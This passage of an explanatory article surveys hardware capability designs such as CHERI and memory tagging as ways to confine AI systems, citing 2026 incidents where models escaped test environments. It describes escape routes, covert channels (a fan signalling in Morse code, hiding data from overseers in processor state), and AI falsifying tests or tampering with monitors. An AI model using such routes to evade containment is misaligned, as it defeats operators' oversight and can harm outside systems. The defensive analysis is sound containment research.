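# Hardware capability architectures for confining AI systems to assigned resources

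## What it means to confine an AI system to its resources

A hardware capability architecture is a processor design in which a program can use a piece of memory only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the memory and grants the right to use it. The processor checks every access and blocks any the token doesn't permit. Computer scientists have designed such machines on and off since the 1960s, mostly to keep ordinary software bugs from causing security breaches. A newer question is whether the same hardware could confine an AI system to the memory, processors and devices its operators assigned, even when the system or someone steering it tries to access more. This question has been pressing since July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' real systems. OpenAI's models exploited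 an unknown software flaw. Anthropic's used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

### The parts of a running AI system

A language model is stored as a very large file of weights, the numbers set by training. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposed design for isolating dangerous models, gives the example of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. The file does nothing until an operator loads the weights into memory and runs an inference program, which is ordinary software that turns a request into numbers, uses the weights to compute a result from them, and turns that result into text.

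The central processor (CPU) runs the inference program, while accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do most of the arithmetic in their own memory. In a typical service, as Mickens and colleagues describe it, the CPU distributes incoming requests among the accelerators, copies data to and from them, and manages caches of intermediate results. To control an accelerator, the CPU needs a driver, which is system software written for that device.

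An agent gives a model access to tools. The model outputs text that specifies a database search, a web page to fetch or some code to run, and a program on the CPU reads the text, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. When people say an AI "opened a file", a CPU program opened it in response to the model's output. This limits what hardware can confine, because a processor checks instructions and addresses, not the meaning of text. If the tool program will send e-mail to anyone, it can send a harmful e-mail without any improper memory access, so the hardware won't block it. The hardware can block improper memory accesses caused by a bug that the model's output triggers in the tool program, or by code the agent runs to search through memory.

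### Addresses, pages and devices

Memory is a long row of numbered bytes, and a pointer is a value that holds one of those numbers. On a conventional processor a pointer is just an integer. A program can add to it or create one from any number, and the processor keeps no record of which object the pointer was for. A program that reads an eleventh item from a list of ten gets whatever is stored after the list.

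The operating system limits which memory a program can reach by dividing memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes. It keeps a page table for each running program, which lists the pages the program may access and whether it may read, write or execute them. The processor's memory management unit looks up every address in the table and stops the program if it finds no suitable entry. Two programs with separate tables cannot reach each other's memory unless the operating system has given them a page in common.

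Nearly every general-purpose computer relies on this, and it works, but it is coarse. The page table belongs to the whole program, so every part of the program can access every page in it. If Llama's 810 gigabytes were in the CPU's memory, they would fill nearly 200 million pages. An attacker who found a bug in a small library for decoding uploaded images, loaded into the same inference program, could use it to read all of them. Engineers can split the program into several smaller ones, each with its own page table, but these then have to communicate through the operating system, which takes extra time.

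The processor reaches most devices the same way it reaches memory, by reading and writing addresses. A network card or a GPU presents its control registers as addresses, and when the driver writes a number to one of them, the card sends a packet or the GPU starts a computation. Controlling which addresses a program may use therefore also controls which devices it may command. In a design by Mickens and colleagues, the processor cores that run the model's code cannot address GPUs or any other devices, and must leave requests in shared memory for a separate core to examine. Many devices can also read and write memory without passing through the CPU's checks, so a separate unit, the IOMMU, has to limit their access.

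All of these mechanisms depend on other parts of the system working correctly. A page table, for example, protects nobody if the operating system fills it in wrongly. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Security engineers try to keep it small because a single mistake in any part of it can undo the guarantee. On an ordinary server it includes the processor, the core of the operating system and usually the drivers, which together run to millions of lines of code. In the design by Mickens and colleagues, it consists of the chips, the supervising software, the physical safeguards (such as equipment that can disconnect the network cables) and the detector that decides whether a model is misbehaving. They only partly trust the human administrators, and require them to vote on important decisions.

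### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. Lampson treated the problem of stopping that program from opening the customer's other files as more or less solved. He worried that the program would pass on the data it had properly received, because a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence. For Lampson, confinement meant that no program, however hostile, could leak the data, even if the restrictions stopped some honest programs from working.

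He sorted the ways a program can leak information into three kinds. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to have. His example was the bill for the service, which the program's owner has to see. Even when its format is tightly restricted, the bill can carry a few bits or a few tens of bits of hidden information. Storage channels are places that the program can write and an outsider can read, including some that are not obviously storage. For example, if a system stops one program from writing a file while another reads it, the reader can signal by opening and closing the file, and the other program can detect the signal by trying to write. Covert channels are not meant for communication. A program can vary how heavily it uses the disk, which changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can time the difference. The signal is noisy, but suitable coding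 can get a message through slowly as long as the effect is not zero.

An agent has all three kinds of channel. Its answers and tool calls are legitimate channels, its scratch files and logs are storage channels, and any other program on the same machine can measure how long its computations take.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program cannot call any other program. He thought this quite impractical, since even waiting for a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, the core of the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if they are confined too or if the customer trusts them. Under a rule he called masking, the customer must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The supervisor must enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk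 accesses. A less wasteful alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

Confinement then depends on a supervisor that blocks every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. According to Purdue University course slides summarising his paper, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones would require unreasonable sacrifices.

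Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the idea to AI as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". His essay *The AI containment problem* restates Lampson's rules for AI and describes a new covert channel, in which an AI signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

Lampson's definition does not fit AI systems exactly. He required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, because a program with a memory can collect data and leak it later. Agents that keep notes between sessions break that rule by design. Lampson's leaks also needed an outside accomplice to receive them, but Mickens and colleagues consider a model that hides information from its overseers in the processor's internal state and retrieves it later, so that the sender and receiver are the same program. Operators of AI systems also worry about damage. A deleted database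 is a failure of confinement even if no data leaked. For AI, the term therefore has to cover both leakage and the unauthorised access that Lampson set aside, and capability hardware mainly addresses the latter.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Controlling access looks less solved than it did in 1973, largely because most systems give a program far more access than its job needs. Suppose an agent writes a short script to count the words in one document and runs it under its user's account. The script can open every other file that the user can open, and can probably connect to the network, though nobody decided that it should. Rights like these are called ambient authority. A program has them because of who started it or where it runs, without having to present anything.

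In a capability system, the script would start with only a token for the one document. *Objects as Secure Capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes an operating system that worked this way. Each program came with a manifest of what it needed, which the system granted or refused, and the program received the resulting objects when it started. The system had no classical ambient authority, so a program could act only through the objects it held.

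The usual alternative is the access control list, which is stored with the resource and names the users who may act on it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects as a myth the idea, often found in textbooks, that the two schemes are the same table read by column or by row, and points to differences that the table leaves out. With access lists, a program names a file in one step and the system looks up the program's rights in another. A capability both names a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program cannot name a resource without holding that right. (Separating the two makes possible the "confused deputy", a program that somebody tricks into using its own rights on their behalf.) Access lists also tend to assign rights to user accounts, because somebody has to keep the lists up to date, while capability systems distinguish every running instance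 of a program. Ten AI agents under one account therefore have identical rights with access lists, but a capability system can give each agent a different set.

Miller and his co-authors also reject the old claim that capabilities cannot confine anything because holders can pass them on. In the systems they describe, a program can send a message only to something for which it already holds a capability. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice must therefore hold capabilities for both, so a transfer cannot connect two objects that had no path between them. One can check that a group of programs cannot pass authority out by graphing which programs hold capabilities for which objects and looking for any connection between the group and the rest.

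This is a strong argument about authority, but it does not cover Lampson's covert channels. Two programs that share a processor cache can affect each other's timing even when the graph has no line between them.

### What the containment papers asked for

Work on containers for AI predates today's agents. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy started from the premise that careful researchers would test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas, before using it. They wrote in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that a container should stop the system from falsifying its tests, tampering with its monitors, acquiring more computing resources, leaving dormant copies of itself in device firmware and attacking machines on the internet. Unplugging the network would deal with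 only the last of these. They also wanted a container that independent experts could come to trust after long review, and that was convenient enough that researchers would not break it to get their work done.

For mechanisms they went to existing tools, in five groups:

- physical isolation, or "airgapping";
- programming languages whose rules keep code away from memory it should not touch, such as the Java sandbox;
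- operating-system sandboxes, in which a program gives up most of its access to the system before any risky code runs;
- virtual machines, which use processor features to run several operating systems apart on one computer;
- instruction-level emulation, in which software imitates the processor step by step, at a heavy cost in speed.

They recommended combining groups, because every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

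They also graded containment by how much it would burden the researchers. Light containment meant convenient measures such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment could add overhead, provided that costs stayed within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment had to withstand a superintelligence, using drastic measures such as letting the system answer only a handful of yes/no questions. (Ten such answers can carry at most ten bits of information.) They listed "specialized hardware" under medium containment without further detail, and suggested elsewhere that security features in future processors might strengthen virtual machines, but said little else about processor design. They noted that GPU drivers have a complicated attack surface and unavoidably need low-level access to the hardware. They were not sure what to do about this beyond checking and limiting the commands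 that programs send to the GPU, or modifying open-source drivers.

They pictured a laboratory with a cluster of machines connected to each other but not to the internet. They saw containment as a way to gain time for testing, not as a long-term solution. Many current agents need a network to be useful, which rules out the simplest of the five mechanisms for them and makes the boundaries inside the machine more important.

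Published work takes four positions on how to build those boundaries. Some researchers argue that capability machines can keep a program to what its operators granted it by checking every pointer. Others propose memory tagging or typed instruction sets as alternatives. Mickens and his co-authors would put the model on physically separate processors. A fourth group replies that the authority people give an agent matters more than any boundary in memory. The four groups disagree about what anyone has proved, about whether the software above the hardware keeps the boundaries intact, about accelerators and devices, about side channels, and about how far anyone can trust the physical chip.

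## How capability machines limit what a program can reach

Capability machines are the oldest of the four approaches. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, and hardware designers spent much of the next two decades trying to build processors around them, but most of those machines disappeared. The leading design today is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and SRI International, a non-profit research institute, have been developing since 2010. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) specifies the ninth version of CHERI and argues for the design at length.

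### From the CAP computer to CHERI

Cambridge built an early capability machine, the CAP computer, between 1970 and 1977. Each program had a table of capabilities, and each capability described one segment of memory. An address consisted of two numbers. The first selected a capability from the table, and the second, 16 bits long, gave a position inside the segment that capability described. To stop programs from forging capabilities, CAP stored capabilities in separate segments from ordinary data, where the instructions that write data could not reach them.

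CHERI's designers single out one flaw in this scheme. CAP programs did their address arithmetic on ordinary numbers, so a position that grew past 16 bits overflowed into the table entry number, and the processor silently used a different segment. The program still couldn't reach anything outside its table, but a bug could make it use the wrong segment among those it was allowed to use. Sharing was also awkward because the number 12 didn't refer to the same entry in another program's table.

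Other companies marked special words in memory with extra bits, called tags. The Burroughs B5000, designed in 1961, had one tag bit per word to separate instructions from data, and the later B6500 had three, which also marked pointers. Unlike CAP's designers, Burroughs made the compiler a privileged program, so protection depended on the compiler having no errors or malicious code. IBM's System/38 used four tag bits for each capability. Intel's iAPX 432, which failed, had the most extensive hardware support, covering whole software objects and the rules for calling them.

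Looking back, the computer scientist Denning thought these machines had failed for the usual reason large projects fail, which is that their builders underestimated the cost of reworking an entire system. Watson and colleagues put more weight on changes elsewhere in computing. From the 1980s, processor designers adopted small sets of simple instructions, an approach known as RISC, and gave up microcode, the internal program that older processors used to carry out complicated operations. CAP had relied on microcode to search its tables. Meanwhile, operating-system and security researchers were moving protection from the processor into small software kernels, and the industry settled on fixed-size pages.

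The CHERI team started work in October 2010 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. They tried to avoid the drawback Denning described, so CHERI keeps page tables, existing operating systems and the C language, and adds capabilities inside each program's memory. By October 2011 a small kernel was running a sandboxed program on a reprogrammable chip, and by May 2012 the FreeBSD operating system could start on the prototype.

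Getting C programs to work took longer, because C programmers sometimes move a pointer past the end of an array and back again, which a strict capability would not allow. In 2014 the CHERI team separated a capability's current address from its bounds, so that a program could move the address without being able to widen the bounds. A year later they had cut the size of a capability from 256 bits to 128. Most C code now needs little change beyond recompiling. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, joined the work in 2014 and announced an experimental CHERI processor, Morello, in 2019.

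### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit processor, an ordinary pointer takes 64 bits, while a CHERI capability takes 128 bits plus a validity tag that the hardware stores separately.

| Field | Bits | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 | The location the program is currently pointing at |
| Bounds | 27 | The lowest and highest addresses the program may use, in compressed form |
| Permissions | 16 | What the program may do there (12 bits for the hardware, 4 for software) |
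| Object type | 18 | Whether the capability is sealed, and with which type |
| Flag | 1 | A setting that has no effect on authority |
| Validity tag | 1, stored separately | Whether the other bits are a genuine capability |

Most of the security comes from the tag. Memory has one tag for every 16 bytes, and tags have no addresses, so a program cannot write to them as it writes to data. The instruction meant for copying capabilities copies the tag too. If a program overwrites even one byte of a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag in the same indivisible step.

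Capabilities don't need to be secret. A program can read one as 128 bits of data, print it or send it across a network, but if the same bits come back, they have no tag and the processor won't accept them as a pointer. An attacker therefore can't forge a capability by guessing its bits, however many attempts they make. By contrast, a common defence on today's machines relies on secrecy. It puts a program's parts at random addresses, which a patient attacker can often guess or leak.

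Standard memory chips have no room for tags. The prototypes therefore set aside less than 1% of memory for a tag table that only the memory controller can access. The first version added about 10% to memory traffic. A later version, which skips large regions that contain no capabilities, reduced this to less than 2%.

The bounds are compressed because two full 64-bit limits would double the size of a capability again. Compression works because the limits usually share their leading digits with the address, but it makes the bounds of larger regions less precise. For regions under 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), the bounds are exact to the byte. For regions of 4 KiB or more, both limits must generally be multiples of 2^(k−9), where 2^k is the largest power of two that fits in the length. A 4 KiB buffer needs limits that are multiples of 8 bytes, and an 8 GiB region needs multiples of 16 MiB. The 810 gigabytes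 of weights in Llama 3.1 would need multiples of 1 GiB, which would add about 0.7 gigabytes of padding at the end, less than a thousandth of the total.

The memory allocator can add this padding with little trouble. But a programmer who wants a capability for an odd-sized piece in the middle of a large region may get bounds slightly wider than the piece, which include some of the neighbouring memory. The new bounds never extend beyond those of the capability from which the new one was derived.

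CHERI has permissions for loading data, storing data and executing code, and separate permissions for loading and storing *capabilities*. If a program tries to store a valid capability without the permission, the processor stops it and passes control to the operating system (a trap). If it loads one without the permission, it gets the bits without the tag. Suppose two compartments share a buffer, and each has permission to load and store data there but not capabilities. They can exchange any bytes, but neither can pass the other a usable pointer through it, even if they are working together. The designers realised they might need this separation when they tried to state CHERI's security guarantees formally.

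### How one capability comes from another

When the processor starts, it has a few root capabilities that cover all addresses with every permission. Every other valid capability comes from these by a chain of permitted instructions. CHERI's designers call this valid provenance. The firmware passes capabilities to the operating system, which passes narrower ones to each program, and the program can pass still narrower ones to its own parts. Under the specification, firmware and system software are responsible for clearing old tags from memory before programs use it, because a leftover tag would amount to a capability that nobody had granted.

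Each step in the chain obeys monotonicity, which means a new capability can have no more authority than its parent. To change permissions, a program supplies a pattern of bits, and the processor keeps only the permissions present in both the pattern and the original, so the instruction cannot add any. A program can request wider bounds, but the resulting capability has its tag cleared, and the processor traps when the program tries to use it. Early versions of CHERI trapped on the request itself. The designers changed this partly because Arm's architecture limits which instructions may trap, and partly because software can easily check a tag and recover.

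CHERI also fixes CAP's problem of using the wrong authority by accident. Every load, store and jump uses one specific capability, and the processor never searches the program's other capabilities for one that would allow the access. This helps prevent the confused deputy problem. When a program gives the operating system a buffer to fill, the system can use the program's own capability for that buffer. If the system miscalculates the length and tries to write past the end, the processor traps, even though the system has other capabilities that cover all of memory.

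Capability machines can also run old software that treats pointers as plain numbers. The processor checks all of the software's memory accesses against a single default capability. An operator could confine an unmodified inference library to a compartment this way, but the library's bugs would be as dangerous to its own data as before.

### Sealed entry points

Under monotonicity alone, a confined program could never call a service that has more authority than it does. For example, it couldn't send an answer to a user unless it could also control the network card. Sealing solves this problem. A program can hold, copy and pass on a sealed capability, but cannot load or store through it. If the program changes any part of the sealed capability, the tag is cleared.

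The simplest kind is a sealed entry point, shortened to "sentry" in CHERI. It contains a capability for a service's code, and the holder can only jump to it. The processor then unseals the capability and starts the code at the address stored inside, in a single step, so the holder cannot skip the service's opening checks by starting elsewhere. Once running, the service can load further capabilities stored alongside its code that the caller could not read, such as one for a device.

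A second kind joins two sealed capabilities, one for code and one for the data it works on. Both carry the same object type, and a special instruction checks that the types match before it unseals them and jumps to the code. If a program holds several pairs of the same type, it can combine any code with any data among them, so a service that should allow only some combinations must check them itself.

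In CHERI, authority can grow only through a sealed call or a trap, and both transfer control at the same moment from the confined program to code that someone else chose.

### Why the reachable set is a limit

These rules support an argument about what any program can do, based on the program's reachable set at a given moment. This set contains the capabilities in the processor's registers and any the program could load from memory, starting with those in the registers and then using each one it loads. It also contains every narrower version of these capabilities, and anything sealed that the program has the authority to unseal.

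Until control passes to another compartment, no instruction can add to the set of capabilities a program can reach. Arithmetic on numbers creates no capability. Narrowing or unsealing a capability gives a version that was already in the set. Loading a capability from memory only moves it into a register, and storing one only puts another copy somewhere the program could already write. Storing ordinary data can destroy a capability but cannot make one. If Rₙ is the reachable set after n instructions, then Rₙ₊₁ is contained in Rₙ, so until such a transfer the program stays within R₀, the set it started with, however long it runs.

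This argument holds regardless of who wrote the program or what it is trying to do. Watson and colleagues assume that the attacker can run any machine code, so an operator who puts code in a compartment does not have to trust the compiler that produced it. The same limit applies to a script an agent has just written, a library that people have reviewed for years, and code that an attacker injects through a bug nobody has thought of yet. I think this is CHERI's strongest advantage for confining AI, because most other software defences require their designers to anticipate something about the attack.

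The set can still grow if another compartment returns a capability from a call or stores one in memory that the program can load from. An operator therefore has to examine all the compartments that can exchange capabilities, much as Miller and colleagues proposed for software capability systems. Confinement also depends on trusted software handing out the right capabilities at the start, and on the operating system, which still controls the page tables, not changing what the addresses refer to. Withdrawing a capability is harder than granting it because copies may be anywhere in memory. Researchers have machine-checked proofs of several of these properties for the instruction set, but the properties don't cover leaks through caches and timing.

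Part of the case for CHERI over page tables is speed. Ordinary processes need the operating system's help to share memory, whereas one CHERI compartment can pass another a pointer. CHERI's designers aimed to make a call between compartments take about as long as a function call, however much memory the two share. If they succeeded, engineers can put a boundary around something as small as an image decoder without slowing the program much.

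### An inference program, address by address

Suppose an operator runs a small language model on a CHERI processor, with the CPU doing the arithmetic. The CPU's checks would not cover a GPU's own memory accesses. The inference program has one capability for its own code, plus the three capabilities below. The addresses are invented and written in hexadecimal, where 0x1000 means 4,096.

| Capability | Addresses | What it permits |
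|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0x100000000 to 0x2FFFFFFFF (8 GiB) | Loading data |
| Request buffer | 0x20000 to 0x20FFF (4 KiB) | Loading and storing data and capabilities |
| Output service | Sealed entry point at 0x40000 | Jumping to it |

The operator has also made the default capability invalid, so plain numbers cannot serve as pointers. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) gives the formal definition of a load instruction from an early version of the design. In that definition, the processor checks that the capability is tagged and unsealed, that it permits loading, and that all the requested bytes are within bounds. It then checks alignment and looks up the address in the page table, which can still block the access.

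| What the program tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Load a weight from 0x100000000 | Succeeds |
| Store a new weight there | Traps, because the capability does not permit storing |
| Load from 0x300000000 through the weights capability | Traps, at the first byte past the upper bound |
| Store a byte at 0x20FFF, the end of the buffer | Succeeds |
| Store the next byte, at 0x21000 | Traps |
| Extend the buffer capability to 0x21FFF | Gives a copy without a tag, which traps on use |
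| Use the number 0x100000000 as a pointer | Traps, because a number has no tag |
| Load the output service's code through the sealed capability | Traps |
| Move the sealed capability's address forward by 16 bytes | Clears the tag, so a later jump traps |
| Jump to the sealed capability unchanged | Succeeds, and the service starts at 0x40000 |

Suppose the program saves a copy of the weights capability in its buffer, at 0x20100. That address is a multiple of 16, so the copy keeps its tag. A hostile request then makes the program write eight bytes of text at 0x20108, over the half of the capability that holds its bounds and permissions. The attacker has chosen bytes that encode permission to store. The write succeeds, because the program may write anywhere in its buffer, but the hardware clears the tag. The 16 bytes now look like a capability for changing the weights, but without the tag they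 are only data. The program can load them into a register, but trying to use them as a pointer causes a trap. The original capability is still in its own register and works as before.

When the program has an answer to send, it can make a narrower, read-only capability for just the answer's bytes in the buffer and jump to the output service with it. The jump creates a sealed capability for returning. Before jumping, the program should clear its other registers, or the service will receive the weights capability too. The service has to do the same before it returns. CHERI has a fast instruction for clearing registers, but the software has to use it.

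An attacker who takes over the inference program completely still can't change the weights or write anywhere outside the buffer, and can reach the network only through the output service. But the program has permission to read all the weights, so the attacker could send the whole model through that service in 2,097,152 calls of 4 KiB each. The processor would allow every call. This is Lampson's legitimate channel, and only the output service can close it, by checking or limiting what it sends.

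A more careful operator would put the code that decodes requests in its own compartment, with access only to the buffer. Attackers are most likely to take over that code because it is the first to handle hostile requests. If they did, they could reach only the 4 KiB buffer and not the model's weights.

### A FreeBSD flaw found with an AI model

In 2026 the CHERI team had a chance to try its protection on a flaw that a researcher had found with an AI model. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), published on 26 March, credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" with discovering the flaw, CVE-2026-4747. Code that checks signatures on packets arriving at a file server copied part of each packet into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. The flaw was in every supported version of FreeBSD. On servers that had loaded the affected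 module, an attacker could use it to run code in the kernel and control the whole machine.

On an ordinary processor, a packet too large for its buffer overwrites the adjacent memory. That memory usually includes the return address, which is where the program should go when the current function ends. An attacker who controls that address can redirect the program.

CheriBSD, the CHERI team's version of FreeBSD, contains the same code. In *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, Davis describes how a security researcher in the Cambridge group studied the public exploits and reproduced their first step, the overflow, on CheriBSD. The processor trapped with a bounds violation before the packet could corrupt any memory. The kernel then shut down, so an attacker would have crashed the machine instead of taking control of it. Davis says this lowers the severity from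 "Critical" to "High", and argues that an unexpected reboot is much better than a takeover. A crash is still a serious fault in a file server, particularly if the attacker can repeat it.

The result is convincing for this flaw, since the check is deterministic and the same packet should cause a trap every time. But CHERI should handle this kind of flaw best, because a buffer overflow exceeds the bounds of a pointer. A bounds check would not catch a program that accepts the wrong password. The result is also a single case, reported by people who work on CHERI.

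Eftimakis wrote *AI has compressed the attack timeline* for the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology. He argues that AI now lets attackers exploit flaws faster than people can patch them, so hardware has to limit the damage an unpatched flaw can do. He offers no test results for CHERI. Davis, however, thinks it is unclear whether AI has radically changed bug-finding or is one more technique that reaches places the older ones missed.

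The test examined memory safety. The model had helped a researcher find a bug, but nobody tested whether a compartment could confine the model. The test also did not show that a compartment could contain the fault. Davis suggests that with suitable compartments the packet-checking code might fail while the rest of the kernel kept running, though the CHERI team is still researching how to do that.

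## Memory tagging and typed instruction sets as alternatives

Adopting CHERI requires a new processor and software that has been recompiled and partly rewritten. Researchers who favour other designs argue that hardware can give much of the same protection with less work, or can enforce rules that a pointer's bounds and permissions cannot express. Memory tagging is the leading design of the first kind. Designs of the second kind attach a type or a programmable label to every word of data.

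Good evidence supports the argument that memory tagging is easier to adopt than CHERI and slows software less. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, adapted six database systems to memory tagging but only four to CHERI. They could not adapt MySQL to CHERI, for example, because it depends on an encryption library that nobody had converted to use capabilities for every pointer. They put the slowdown at about 10% for tagging and 20–60% for CHERI, although Redis, a simple in-memory store, slowed by only 1% with tagging and 5% with CHERI.

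Differences between the test machines may explain some of this gap. The tagging tests ran on a commercial server with 192 cores, and the CHERI tests ran on Morello, a research prototype with four. The databases are also a hard case for CHERI because they contain many pointers, which CHERI doubles in size. A model's weights are arrays of plain numbers, so CPU inference should have less overhead.

### How memory tagging works

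Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, introduced in 2018, divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a 4-bit tag. Each pointer also carries a tag, in upper bits that the address doesn't need. When a program requests memory, the allocator picks a tag, writes it on every block of the allocation and returns a pointer with the same tag. The processor compares the pointer's tag with the block's tag at every load and store. When the program frees the memory, the allocator can change the tag so that old pointers no longer match.

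Suppose an image decoder has a 64-byte buffer whose four 16-byte blocks all have tag 4, and the next allocation has tag 1. If the decoder writes a 65th byte through its buffer pointer, the processor compares 4 with 1 and reports a fault. The allocator can ensure that such overflows are caught by always giving neighbouring allocations different tags. But a bad pointer may lead somewhere far away, or to memory that the allocator has since given to another part of the program. The tag there is effectively random, so it has a 1-in-16 chance of matching the pointer's tag and allowing the access. Tagging also misses an overflow from one field of an object into the next, because the whole object has one tag.

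Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors*, cite a Microsoft analysis of the company's own memory-safety flaws. Tagging would reliably stop about 13% of them, the overflows into adjacent memory. For another 53%, which involve stale pointers or jumps to distant memory, it would have about a 94% chance of stopping an attack. Serebryany, Stepanov and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety*, called that figure "borderline tolerable". 8-bit tags would raise it to 99.6% but take more memory. They saw the main benefit as finding bugs in software already in use, for which 94% is more than enough.

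Memory tagging gives weaker protection against an attacker who can try again. If a tool program restarts after each crash with new random tags, the chance that at least one bad access gets through in n attempts is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ. This passes 50% at 11 attempts and 95% at 47, and an automated agent could make 47 attempts quickly. But nearly every failed attempt causes a crash that the operator can see, and an operator who stops the agent at the first tag fault limits its chance of success to 1 in 16. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about spyware, which loses much of its value if it keeps crashing the victim's phone and triggering crash reports to the manufacturer.

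The processor can check tags in two main ways. Synchronous checking stops a faulty access before it completes and identifies the instruction responsible. Asynchronous checking lets the access finish and sets a flag, which the operating system normally reads at the program's next system call. Before then, the program can do little outside its own memory, but it could pass data through any memory it shares with another program, so confinement needs synchronous checking.

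The slowdown from synchronous checking depends heavily on the chip. Noh and colleagues ran a standard set of test programs on the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone. The programs slowed by 56% on average, and one ran 6.64 times slower. On AmpereOne, a server processor, the same set slowed by 10%. A newer set slowed by 3% on AmpereOne and 2% on Apple's M5. Arm's reference design also reserves about 3% of memory for the tags, or about 25 gigabytes for the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1. AmpereOne avoids this by storing the tags in spare bits meant for error correction.

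Most programs need little work to adopt memory tagging. According to Kaushik and colleagues, an application needs at most to be relinked with an allocator that supports tagging. The other hardware protections in this section are much harder to adopt.

Memory tagging hinders an attacker who has to exploit a bug in someone else's program. Unlike CHERI's bounds, however, it does not restrict hostile code to a set of addresses. A tag is only a number, and a program can use ordinary instructions to read the tags on its own memory and set the tags on its own pointers. Legitimate software sometimes needs to do this. Meignan--Masson and colleagues, for example, used the tag-reading instruction to adapt an index that rebuilds its pointers as it runs. Machine code that an agent writes and runs inside the same process can use these instructions too, so an operator would still have to put that code in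 a separate process or a software sandbox.

### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple has built the most thorough protection based on memory tagging so far. It released Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 and later brought it to Macs with the M5 chip. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes three layers. In the first, memory allocators keep objects of different types on separate pages, so an attacker cannot easily make the program treat one type of object as another. The second uses tags to separate small objects of the same type, because pages are too coarse to do so. The third keeps attackers from learning the tags, including through leaks from the processor's speculative execution.

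Apple rejected asynchronous checking because the delay gives attackers time to act. It also worked with Arm to revise the specification. The original did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so a bad pointer could reach it freely. The revision closes most of that gap.

The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system programs. Apple's attack team worked on it from 2020 to 2025 and tried to rebuild exploits that spyware companies had used against iPhones. The team could not get any of them to work, even by swapping in new bugs for those that no longer worked. Apple conceded that a few kinds of bug still work, including overflows inside a single allocation, but said they were extremely rare and rarely sufficient for a full attack.

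In May 2026, researchers at the security company Calif announced a working exploit against the macOS kernel on an M5 Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) switched on. They had developed it with help from Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Dang (2026) reported in *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* that Apple's fixes were available by late July.

Calif wrote that the protection "was never meant to be hacker-proof", which is fair. Apple had promised to make attacks much more expensive, and one successful attack by specialists does not refute that. But it does show the difference between a mitigation and a guarantee. A mitigation raises the price of an attack, so its value depends on what attackers can afford, and AI is making their work cheaper. A guarantee says that certain accesses cannot happen, whoever attempts them. CHERI's bounds rule is one. It can still fail if the chip has a design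 fault or the software hands out the wrong capabilities, but it doesn't get weaker just because attackers get better. (Whether CHERI would have stopped this particular exploit is a separate question, since a kernel can make many mistakes without exceeding any pointer's bounds.)

This matters more for confining an AI system than the 10% or 50% difference in speed. An operator who relies on tagging assumes that the model is not much better at writing exploits than the people who tested the defence, and Apple's testers finished in 2025.

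### Machines that know what a word is

On an ordinary processor, the same 64 bits can be a number, a pointer or an instruction, depending on how the program uses them. Many attacks exploit this, for example by overwriting a function's return address with the attacker's text. A typed machine stores a type beside each word. The attacker's text is typed as numbers and keeps that type wherever the program copies it, so when the function tries to return, the processor finds a number where it needs a code pointer and stops, regardless of what the text contains.

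CHERI's validity tag is a minimal type tag that distinguishes only capabilities from everything else. IBM's System/38, which went on sale in 1979, had a similar mechanism in hardware and a much richer set of types in software. Each pointer took 16 bytes, with a hidden tag bit for every four bytes. Ordinary writes cleared the tag bits, and the machine accepted a pointer only if all four bits were set.

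Compilers for IBM's System/38 produced code for an abstract machine whose objects had types such as program, queue and user profile. An instruction for adding an entry to a queue worked only on a queue. IBM's system software translated this code into the processor's own instructions, and users had no approved way to supply those directly. IBM could therefore change the processor without losing its customers' programs. When it moved the AS/400, the System/38's successor, to a new processor family in 1995, the system retranslated existing programs. The line is still in business use as IBM i, unlike Intel's iAPX 432, another typed machine, which was discontinued. But customers have to trust the translator and everything below it, which includes a large amount of IBM's software.

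### SAFE and programmable tags

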